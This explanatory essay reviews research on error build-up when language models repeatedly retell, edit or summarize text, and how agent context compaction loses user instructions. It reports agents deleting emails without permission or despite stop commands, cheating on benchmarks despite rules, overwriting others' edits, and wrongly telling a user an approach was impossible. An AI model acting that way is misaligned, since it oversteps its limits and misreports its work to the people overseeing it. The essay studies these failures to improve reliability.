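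Low temperature stops the drift because, at temperature zero, a given text always leads to the same next text. Once the chain repeats a text, it cycles through the same sequence forever. A repeat has to come eventually, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase sentences 50 times, with each output becoming the next input. Without randomness, most chains soon reached a sentence that no longer changed or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With randomness, the chains produced many more different sentences, and longer starting sentences generally led to more variety. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 steps, but single sentences inside them often did.

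Settling does not bring back what the chain has already lost. Geng and colleagues apply a standard result from information theory. Let X and Y be the probability distributions over the current text in two chains that began differently, and let P be one more step by the same model. Then

KL(XP ‖ YP) ≤ KL(X ‖ Y)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the distributions are. A step can leave the two chains as distinguishable as they were or make them harder to tell apart, but it can't make them easier to tell apart. If a story about a lorry and a story about a bus have both become the same sentence about a bus, no later translation can work out which vehicle was in the original. It could only guess, perhaps with the help of something the model memorized in training.

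### Retelling, and how to locate an attractor

Retelling leaves more room for change than translation does. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Every combination of instruction, model and starting text was run five times, with six models and 20 texts written by people.

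They measured four properties of every text:

- toxicity, a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful
- positivity, a sentiment score from −1 to 1
- difficulty, an index based on sentence length and hard words that roughly gives the years of schooling a reader needs
- length in characters

Perez and colleagues wanted to know whether chains that start with very different values end up near the same one, called an attractor. For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

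final value = I + s × initial value

If another 50 steps have the same effect, the final value can go back into the formula as the new initial value, and so on. When s is between −1 and 1, the results approach a limit:

position of the attractor = I / (1 − s)

strength of the attractor = 1 − s

For length, suppose I is 300 and s is 0.4. The attractor is then 500 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,500 characters would have 900 after one chain, 660 after two and 564 after three. A text of 100 characters would grow to 340, 436 and about 474. The starting length would make no difference even after the first chain if the strength were 1, and nothing would pull the texts together if it were 0.

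Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but even a very slight pull counts, so the strengths are more informative. Attractors were strongest when the model continued a text, weaker when it took inspiration from one, and weakest when it rephrased one. This makes sense because a continuation doesn't have to repeat anything from the text before it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and dropped to almost zero within a few steps.

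The attractor's position often depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions also moved some attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts. The pull therefore reflects how developers trained the particular model, rather than a general property of retelling.

The straight-line formula can return only one attractor position, but with two Llama models, positivity scores ended up in two clusters. The estimated position might then lie between the clusters, where there are few texts. Perez and colleagues checked the method by estimating attractors from the first ten steps and comparing them with the texts after 50. They judged by eye that the predictions were good.

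The first retelling was often a poor guide to the last. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who chose a model for a long chain by comparing single outputs would have picked the one that ended up more toxic.

Not all of this change is error, because a model asked to write a story inspired by a gloomy one can follow that instruction and still write a cheerful one. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) studies the loss of information by counting facts. Gemini 3.0 Flash was given a 195-word news article about a library renovation and told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each later call received the previous call's output and the same instruction, for 100 steps, and the study repeated the whole chain 100 times.

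On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text stayed at around 50 words. The city's name survived to the end of every chain, while percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared within three steps. The instruction asked for a selection, so a shorter text was expected, but the chain repeated the selection 100 times, and a detail that ranked tenth in importance had to be selected every time to survive.

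Ghafouri and Ferrara also ran chains on ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of confidence. On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, so a reader at the end of such a chain can't tell whether the source was sure of its claims. In experiments, human readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

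### Ten round trips through a working document

The largest study of this kind, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), looks at documents that people use at work. It introduces DELEGATE-52, a test that simulates a user who asks a model to make one edit after another to a document and never checks the results. The test covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, subtitles, weaving patterns and Python code. It uses real documents from the internet, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

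Checking thousands of edits by hand would be too expensive, so Laban and colleagues made every edit reversible. For example, one document is a non-profit's ledger. The first instruction is to split it into files by expense type, and the second is to merge them back into one ledger ordered by date. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of some sections, the instructions include recording that information in an extra file.

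The main experiment chained ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session in which the model received the current files, one instruction and some related documents it didn't need. It did not see the original again or any record of earlier edits.

Each field had its own program to score the result. The recipe program extracted the ingredients, steps and tips, compared each with the original, and weighted them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams would lower the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms would not. General measures of similarity were much less reliable. Even GPT 5.4 agreed only moderately with these programs when asked to judge whether two versions were equivalent, and it agreed less when the versions were about the same length.

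Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

As with toxicity, a short test can mislead. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

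The averages hide large differences between fields. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for delegated work in a field if it kept at least 98% after 20 interactions. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with ordinary prose.

Longer documents degraded more. In a smaller test with GPT 5.4, 1,000-token documents kept 91.4% after 20 interactions, while 10,000-token documents kept 59.9%. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%.

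### A few large failures

In most runs, the score fell in large drops rather than little by little, even though the average fell by only a few points each round trip. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. Such failures made up about 80% or more of the total loss for every model, and 81% for GPT 5.4.

By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one critical failure. These failures lowered the average score across all runs by 26.4 points, so the affected runs lost about 48 points each on average (26.4 / 0.55). All the smaller drops together lowered the average by only about 6 points. A user would typically get back a document that was either in fairly good condition or seriously damaged. Stronger models had critical failures less often and later. Gemini 3.1 Pro had them in 38% of its runs.

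In terms of the imitation-learning bounds, the harm from one mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. An entry lost while the ledger is split into pieces will be missing from every later version, because nothing in the chain can restore it.

The kind of damage also varied by model. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content by counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients before and after. If a document keeps 18 of its 20 entries and scores 70%, 10 points of the 30-point loss count as deletion, because a tenth of the entries are gone, and the other 20 points count as corruption. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss with GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22 to 27% with the two Claude models.

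This probably makes the stronger models' errors harder to notice, since a few wrong amounts attract less attention than a file that has shrunk by half. However, the count can miss deletions. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the whole error counts as corruption. A second analysis labeled individual failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, with deletions making up 28% to 43% of failures.

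### Why the losses slow down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share of what remained in each of the ten, the final score would have been

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.556

or about 56%. The actual figure was 71.5%. The losses must have become smaller, and in fact GPT 5.4's average score fell by 5.7 points in the first round trip and by 0.6 in the last.

Averaging over easy and hard documents can make the loss per round trip shrink, even if no document recovers and the model doesn't get used to the texts. Suppose two thirds of the documents never lose anything, and the other third lose 17.1% of their remaining content in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is a third of 17.1%, or 5.7%, as before. The average loss then shrinks because the hard documents have less and less content left to lose, while the easy ones keep all of theirs.

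| Round trips | GPT 5.4 | Every document loses 5.7% each time | A third lose 17.1%, the rest nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 74.6% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 71.8% |

No document in the imaginary mixture ever recovers or gets easier to edit, yet the mixture's average stays within about one point of GPT 5.4's at every round trip.

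The real mixture can't be this simple. More than a third of the runs had a critical failure, and the imaginary average would never fall below 66.7%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7%. Its score was still falling slowly, by 7.5 points over the last 50 interactions, and none of the four models in this test reached a plateau. So the easier documents also get damaged, but at a lower rate.

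Critical failures are a better test of the recovery explanation. GPT 5.4 had one in the first round trip in 13.9% of its runs. If the risk had stayed the same, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. A run that has failed once stays in the count even if the document is later repaired, so repairs can't explain the gap. The risk must have fallen among the runs that had not yet failed, as one would expect if the hard documents failed early.

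Some scores rose. GPT 5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but its net loss was 28.5, so its gains were about four points. A gain might be a repair, or a formatting mistake that had confused the scoring program might have gone away. Either way, four points are too few to account for a gap of 16.

Repetition is another likely reason for the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips repeated some of the earlier ones. In a separate test on one document per field, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times, and 67% when the edits varied. After the first time, a repeated edit did little new damage. Laban and colleagues think the main experiment would have shown greater losses if every document had had ten different edits.

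In the first round trip the model edits a document that people wrote, and after that it edits its own version, so these results are also evidence about distribution shift. If the model found its own writing much harder to edit, the losses should speed up, but they slow down. Averaging could hide a moderate effect that speeds them up, and in some badly damaged documents an earlier error had made a later instruction impossible to carry out. But occasional serious mistakes that the model has no way to undo are enough to explain most of the decline.

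### Would better tools help?

In the main experiment the model had to write out every changed file in full, so it could alter lines unrelated to the edit. Laban and colleagues therefore also tested four GPT models with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. GPT 5.4 used code for nearly half of its changes and GPT 4.1 for only a tenth. For the remaining changes, the models mostly still wrote out the files in full.

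The programmer Simon Willison objected to this setup in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper. He argued that writing a whole file through a tool still passes the text through the model, with an extra step. Coding agents usually have commands that replace or insert a particular piece of text and leave the rest unchanged.

That is a good objection for the edits people request most often, such as correcting a date in a contract, but it is weaker for many of the edits in DELEGATE-52, which rearrange an entire document. When a model sorts a ledger into categories, a short program could move the entries without retyping them, but the model must still decide where each one belongs. Laban and colleagues excluded tasks that a simple script could do alone.

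Other commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how much targeted commands help. One developer of coding tools doubted that they are more accurate than full rewrites with recent models, and thought their main advantages were speed and cost. Another reported that code comments disappear when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, moves part of a function to another file. Several pointed out that many office workers have no special tools and paste documents into a chat window. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion had rerun the test with a better editor.

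Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long chains of edits with little human checking, and gives a loss of 19 to 34% for strong models after 20 interactions and less than 1% for Python. Microsoft adds that the tools in the experiment do not represent commercial products, which can include verification steps and field-specific software. The study also didn't measure whether users were satisfied or got their work done.

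All of this is consistent with the paper, which had already described its tools as basic. But the clarification gives no figures for the commercial systems. Verification may well remove most of the damage, but the study offers no evidence either way.

An agent can copy every word of a text correctly and still erase someone else's changes. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that has to change a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then saves the full text it read earlier, changing only the title, and overwrites the co-author's revision. *RevGuard* proposes a contract that fixes in advance which parts of a document an agent may change, and that the agent can't quietly extend partway through. This would prevent damage outside the permitted parts, but not a wrong figure inside them.

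### What a round trip can't measure

A round trip gives one score for two edits, so if the merged ledger is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the split or the merge caused the error. A high score doesn't prove that the first edit was good either, because a model that ignored both instructions and returned the ledger unchanged would get 100%.

Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT 5.4 classify more than 12,000 edits. The models at least partly attempted the task in 94% of them, but did only part of it in about one edit in six. A partial edit is usually easier to reverse, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

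Other features of the test may exaggerate the damage. People seldom ask for a file to be split up and then put back together, and they tend to keep old versions, so they could return to the original when something looks wrong. A small syntax error that a person could fix in seconds might also lower the score a lot if it stops the scoring program from reading part of a file. Laban and colleagues adjusted the programs to tolerate common errors of this kind, but they acknowledge that some scoring errors remain.

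The study did not include a human comparison. A person asked to retype a 4,000-token ledger ten times would also make mistakes, but would normally cut and paste instead.

Laban and colleagues repeatedly call the models' errors silent. In the experiment they were silent by design, since no one looked at the documents between edits. Laban and colleagues did not ask accountants or cooks to review the results, so the study doesn't show how many errors people would have caught. Some would be obvious, such as a recipe that has lost half its steps. The evidence from story summaries suggests that readers would miss many of the smaller ones even with the source in front of them. Software that highlights changes would help most with small edits, because after a reorganization it would mark nearly every line.

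Newer models would probably do better, since the final score rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for models released since. Other tests from 2026 suggest that the problem has not gone away. On the 210 document tasks in *DocOps* (2026), agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of more steps and preserve the file's structure. *WordEval* (2026) tests eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word. Many had trouble even with single operations, and the best of them scored lower when a task combined several. Neither test repeats edits on the same document for as long as DELEGATE-52, so they can't show whether the losses still build up at the same rate.

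## Agents that continue from their own summaries

In the DELEGATE-52 experiments, every edit began in a new session, so the model never had to keep track of its earlier work. But an agent that spends hours on one programming task must keep track of what it has done. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a test. It adds every message, action and result to a history, which it sends to the model with each call. Eventually the history exceeds the model's context window, the most text the model can process at once. Most agents then use compaction, in which the model summarizes the history and the agent continues from the summary.

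In February 2026, Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta AI, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue's post, which Willison quoted on his blog, the agent then lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

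### From history to summary

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, analyzed the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and describe the same basic loop in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents:

1. The agent checks the length of its history before each call. Compaction starts at a set limit, for example 95% of the context window.
2. The agent sends the model the history with a request to summarize it.
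3. The summary replaces the history in all later calls.
4. The agent adds new messages and results after the summary until it reaches the limit again.
5. The model then summarizes the old summary together with everything that has happened since.

The content of the summary depends on the prompt used to request it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports that Pi, an open-source coding agent, prompts for a summary with fixed headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Little else is kept word for word apart from the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, though Claude Code also keeps the most recent messages. Some agents delete large, old tool results before resorting to a summary.

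Agents build each summary on the last one because summarizing the full history afresh every time would be slow and expensive, even though most agents still have it on disk. For a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate a cost of $13 and a wait of about 26 minutes per query with Claude Fable 5.

### A summary comes before the question

Tirmazi and colleagues model a single compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the full history and sends Bob a note of limited length. Bob then gets a question and has to answer it from the note, without asking Alice anything, a setup called one-way communication. The paper proves that the shortest summary that allows a given accuracy is exactly as long as the shortest note that does, so known results about one-way communication also apply to summaries.

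Some questions leave little room for compression. Suppose an agent has recorded the N software packages that a project uses, out of U possible ones, and a user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the whole set, which takes at least

N × log₂(U / N) bits

With 100 packages out of a million, that is about 1,300 bits. Simply listing the packages by number would take 2,000.

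Real summaries can fall far short of what is theoretically possible. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was in the set. Answers based on the service's summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space.

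The proof covers only one compaction, and the argument for a series of them is informal. Each compaction works on the output of the one before, so it can discard more information but can't restore what was lost. An agent can recover that information only by going back to the source, for example by rereading a file or searching the saved history. How fast the errors grow over a series of compactions is still an open problem.

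### How many instructions survive

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) placed 20 project decisions in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. Each decision departed from common practice, such as a limit of seven retries instead of three. On average over five runs, 91% of the decisions survived one round of summarizing, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. When decisions were lost, the model used the usual defaults and gave no sign of doubt.

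A Claude model was more open about lost facts. After compressing 2,000 drug measurements, it answered 40% of questions about them correctly and replied that it didn't have the information for the rest. A direct question exposes a gap in the summary, but a model writing a retry function can fill the gap with a reasonable number, such as three.

Zahn and Chana propose a rival memory system, which stores each fact as a separate database entry and scored 100% in these tests. They also compressed the text severely. If the reported ratio of 31 to 1 refers to the original 23,000 characters, the last summary had about 740 characters for 20 decisions and everything else. Their results for facts are hard to reconcile, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly after tenfold compression in one experiment but 40% after 37-fold compression in the other. The 46% is therefore a poor estimate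 for a working agent, though the silent return to defaults is plausible.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's accident with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The agent reviewed an inbox with an instruction not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

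In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed single instructions at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average 17% survived one compaction. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a typical session with a strong model. The methods were mostly small or open models, and each history in one set joined about 128 unrelated chats, so a summarizer could easily treat an early instruction as expired. Results also varied widely by setting, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping anywhere from 7% to 98% of the instructions. But even when the instructions came from real GitHub issues and the histories from agents working on them, no method kept more than 28.6%.

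### Good scores, missing rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on longer tasks. The agents had to reproduce machine learning papers, rebuild a program from its documentation and a runnable copy, or fine-tune a small model. The limit that triggers compaction ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. On average, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest limit and no more than about twice at the highest.

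The limit made no meaningful difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more. The study used only a few tasks per benchmark and ran each twice, so it could have missed small effects.

The same study found that successive summaries left out more of the user's instructions. The program-building task came with three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The rules were in the user's first message, which OpenCode, the agent software in the study, does not preserve. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules,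 the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

These averages combine models with very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept the same share of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would have been left after ten summaries. In fact 36% were left, so a rule that survives the first summary has a better chance of surviving the next. Salle and colleagues could not attribute the cheating in their runs to the lost rules, because it had begun before the first compaction.

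They also examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent. A language model judged that the next summary preserved 81% of 269 instructions. The summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

| Study | Instructions | Compactions | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | 20 decisions in a short simulated project | 1 | 91% |
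| Zahn and Chana | the same | 3 | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues | one instruction at the start of a long history | 1 | 17% |
| Salle and colleagues | three rules against cheating | 1 | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | the same | 10 | 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from real sessions | 1 | 81% |

Scores can stay level while rules disappear from the summaries, because a benchmark mostly measures the finished product. After compaction, an agent can open its own code, reread the paper and rerun its tests, so a gap in the summary may add only a few steps. But the rule against using the internet isn't in any of those files, and breaking it needn't lower the score. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarizing its work favors the information it needs to continue, which doesn't include the rules.

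This also helps explain why instructions about features survive so well. If a user asks for a search box and the agent has half built one, the code reminds the agent of the request, but nothing in the code would remind it of an instruction to leave the login page alone.

### Keeping the facts but losing the place

Compaction can help an agent by clearing away clutter. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that it raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of data-analysis tasks by 6.4 points. But compaction pushed weaker agents into loops. In one group, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

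In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause other than missing facts. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up earlier information again. With limits between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, an agent that dropped its oldest messages did as well as one that summarized them, or slightly better. Summarizing was clearly better only at the tightest limit, with a success rate of 73% against 42% for dropping messages.

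They then compared what the agent would do next under four versions of its context, all ending at the same decision. One was the full history, which served as the reference. For each version they sampled 24 next actions and measured the divergence from the reference, corrected for sampling noise:

divergence = ½ × sum over all actions of |p(action) − q(action)|

Here p and q are the probabilities of an action under the two contexts. The divergence is 0 if the agent chooses every action equally often under both, and 1 if the choices never overlap.

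| Context | Divergence from full history |
|---|---|
| Old summary, then the recent steps word for word | 0.149 |
| New summary covering both | 0.233 |
| Old summary, recent steps left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent steps increased the divergence by 0.140, and summarizing them increased it by 0.084. By this measure, the summary lost about 60% of the effect that the recent steps had on the agent's next action.

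The clearest sign that the agent had lost its place came at the last decision in a run. With a 2,000-token limit, the agent ended the task in 45% of samples when it had a summary, 67% when it had the full history, and 77% when it had only the most recent messages. A list of past actions and results shows where the work stopped, whereas a summary describes progress in general terms and may leave the agent unsure whether any work remains. In another test, the agent's first action after compaction produced an error about 11 percentage points more often than when it kept the recent steps. The agent also repeated lookups more often. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of missing information, a distorted account of progress, and a failure to use what the summary contains.

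Woolford and Suzuki traced one such loss in detail. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, had to fix text that picked up stray line breaks when a user copied it from a terminal. The agent found that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so, but its context was compacted before it had written any code. Afterwards it built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

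Woolford and Suzuki restored the session to the moment before compaction and ran it again many times:

| Method | Runs that kept to the original approach |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Woolford and Suzuki's own method | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which shortens the history by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the model when it asks for a summary. In 26 of the 35 default summaries, the model wrote without qualification that the copy function was out of reach, although the agent had concluded the opposite. In some runs, the agent then treated this claim as something it had confirmed itself. As with self-conditioning, the model took its own earlier mistake as a premise. But the summary's wording can't fully explain the results, because with Qwen it had no clear link to the outcome,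 and in several runs the agent overturned a strongly negative summary. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, none of 20 runs kept to the approach after a default summary.

Woolford and Suzuki's method keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible remarks word for word, drops tool results and reasoning, and lets the agent search the saved session. Even when they blocked access to the old reasoning, 40 of 70 runs with Qwen and 14 of 20 with GPT-6.1 Terra kept to the approach. In many of the Qwen runs, the agent picked up the plan from its earlier remark about checking how the interface was connected. Woolford and Suzuki registered their tests in advance, but they were testing their own tool. All the evidence also comes from one session, which they chose because compaction had gone wrong in it.

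### Training the writer and the reader together

A prompt can instruct a model to keep important details, but the model has to predict which ones it will need. Reinforcement learning can improve those predictions. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, includes compaction in the training of its model Composer. Composer works on a programming task until its context reaches a set length. The software then prompts it for a summary. Composer reasons about what to keep, then continues from the summary and a record of its plan and remaining tasks. One training run can include several summaries.

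As in MemAgent, the reward for the finished task applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Because the same model writes and reads the summaries, training also gives it practice working from its own, which directly addresses the distribution shift.

Cursor compared its trained model with a carefully tuned prompt that was thousands of tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the tuned prompt, and halved the error caused by compaction on Cursor's own benchmark of hard programming tasks. The result held with limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. In one run of 170 turns, an early version of Composer adapted the game Doom to run on a simulated processor and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000.

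Some evidence suggests that a summary has to suit the model that reads it. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than the margin of error. The difference may be because Opus and Haiku come from the same company.

Min and colleagues, however, got large gains from a better prompt alone. They let an agent continue from the same point with and without a candidate summary, counted how many more errors and repeated actions occurred with the summary, and had a model revise the prompt to favor summaries that did less harm. With MiniMax-M3, which they had used to develop the prompt, success on AppWorld rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compaction. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, it rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it reached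 without compaction. A prompt developed on one model can evidently work very well for another, so joint training isn't always necessary.

Like MaxIM, *RECAP* (2026) adds a separate signal for each summary to the reward for the finished task. But a model loses no reward for dropping an instruction that neither of these checks. If the tests pass, a summary that omits "ask before deleting" gets the same reward as one that includes it, and it is shorter. Training could therefore make models drop such instructions more often. Cursor gives no figures on this.

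The Doom summary has sections on the user's goal, the work done, the errors fixed and the next steps, but none on how the user wanted the work done. It also records that the agent had rewritten parts of the program the user had supplied to run the game. Someone reading only the summary couldn't tell whether the user had agreed to this change.

### What a user would have to inspect

A user who looks only at the result is unlikely to notice a lost instruction, because the code may pass its tests and the agent's messages will agree with its summary. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Slipstream* that every step after compaction depends on the summary, so the agent's later behavior can't independently check it. In one of their examples, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The model's summary changed this to removing them everywhere, and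 the agent broke the code. About 90% of the failures they found involved omissions, which are even harder to notice.

To find a missing rule, the user would have to compare the latest summary with the original instructions in the saved transcript. Reading the summary alone isn't enough, because it can omit a rule and still be consistent. Checking earlier summaries isn't enough either, because the rule may already be missing from the first one.

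Even if the rule is still in the agent's context, the user would need to check the log of the agent's actions. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. The summaries may be part of the reason, since at least one restated the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

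Software can do some of this checking. In Chen and colleagues' system, the agent keeps working from the full history while a model writes the summary. A second model then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web research tasks. In the coding tasks, 88% of the errors that showed up did so within three steps of compaction, which is about as long as the summary took to write. But an instruction to ask before deleting may not matter until much later, in which case comparing the summary with those few steps won't reveal that the instruction is missing.

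Wang and colleagues tried a system that extracts standing instructions into a list, separate from the summary, and attaches the list after compaction. More than 90% of instructions survived. On the histories made of unrelated chats, fewer than 40% survived when a prompt specifically asked the summarizer to preserve them in the summary instead. A short list is also much easier for a user to check than a summary or a transcript. For actions as serious as deleting email, the software can require the user's approval each time, which works even if the rule is no longer in the model's context.

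## Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, generation after generation

Unlike compaction, fine-tuning a model on its own outputs changes the weights, so errors and habits in those outputs can pass to the next model. That model may then produce the training data for the one after it. Researchers call each round a generation.

### How variety disappears

The simplest version of the loop needs no language model. Draw n samples from a normal distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw n samples from that one, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. After t rounds,

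expected variance = σ² × ((n − 1) / n)ᵗ

With 10 samples per round, the expected variance falls to 35% of the original after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. With 100 samples, it takes 100 rounds to fall to 37%, or a standard deviation about 0.6 times the original. At the start, about one draw in 370 is at least three standard deviations from the mean. After the 100 rounds, if the mean has not moved, fewer than one in a million are at least that same distance from it.

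Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance across chains constant, but only because a few chains widen enormously. A typical chain still narrows towards zero variance. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from that of the distribution it was drawn from. In the maximum-likelihood version, which divides by n, the chain ends at a single value that has the same variance as one random draw from the original distribution.

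Rare features of text can disappear from one generation to the next. A phrase that appears in one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 texts. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample can't learn it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes model collapse as a progressive loss of information about the real data.

### Replacing the old data or keeping it

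Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported this kind of decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), warning in the abstract that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects". Their experiments covered simple statistical models, image generators and language models. The amount of data stayed the same in every generation, and the generated data always came from the latest model.

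Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the setup in which each generation's text replaces the old, since old text normally stays available when new text appears. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original collection contained. They then trained a new model from scratch, either on the latest batch alone or on the original stories and every batch so far.

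When models were trained on the latest batch alone, prediction error on held-out stories rose with each generation at every model size. By the eighth generation, one of these models was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When models were trained on all the data, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so those data were "real" only in that they came from outside the loop.

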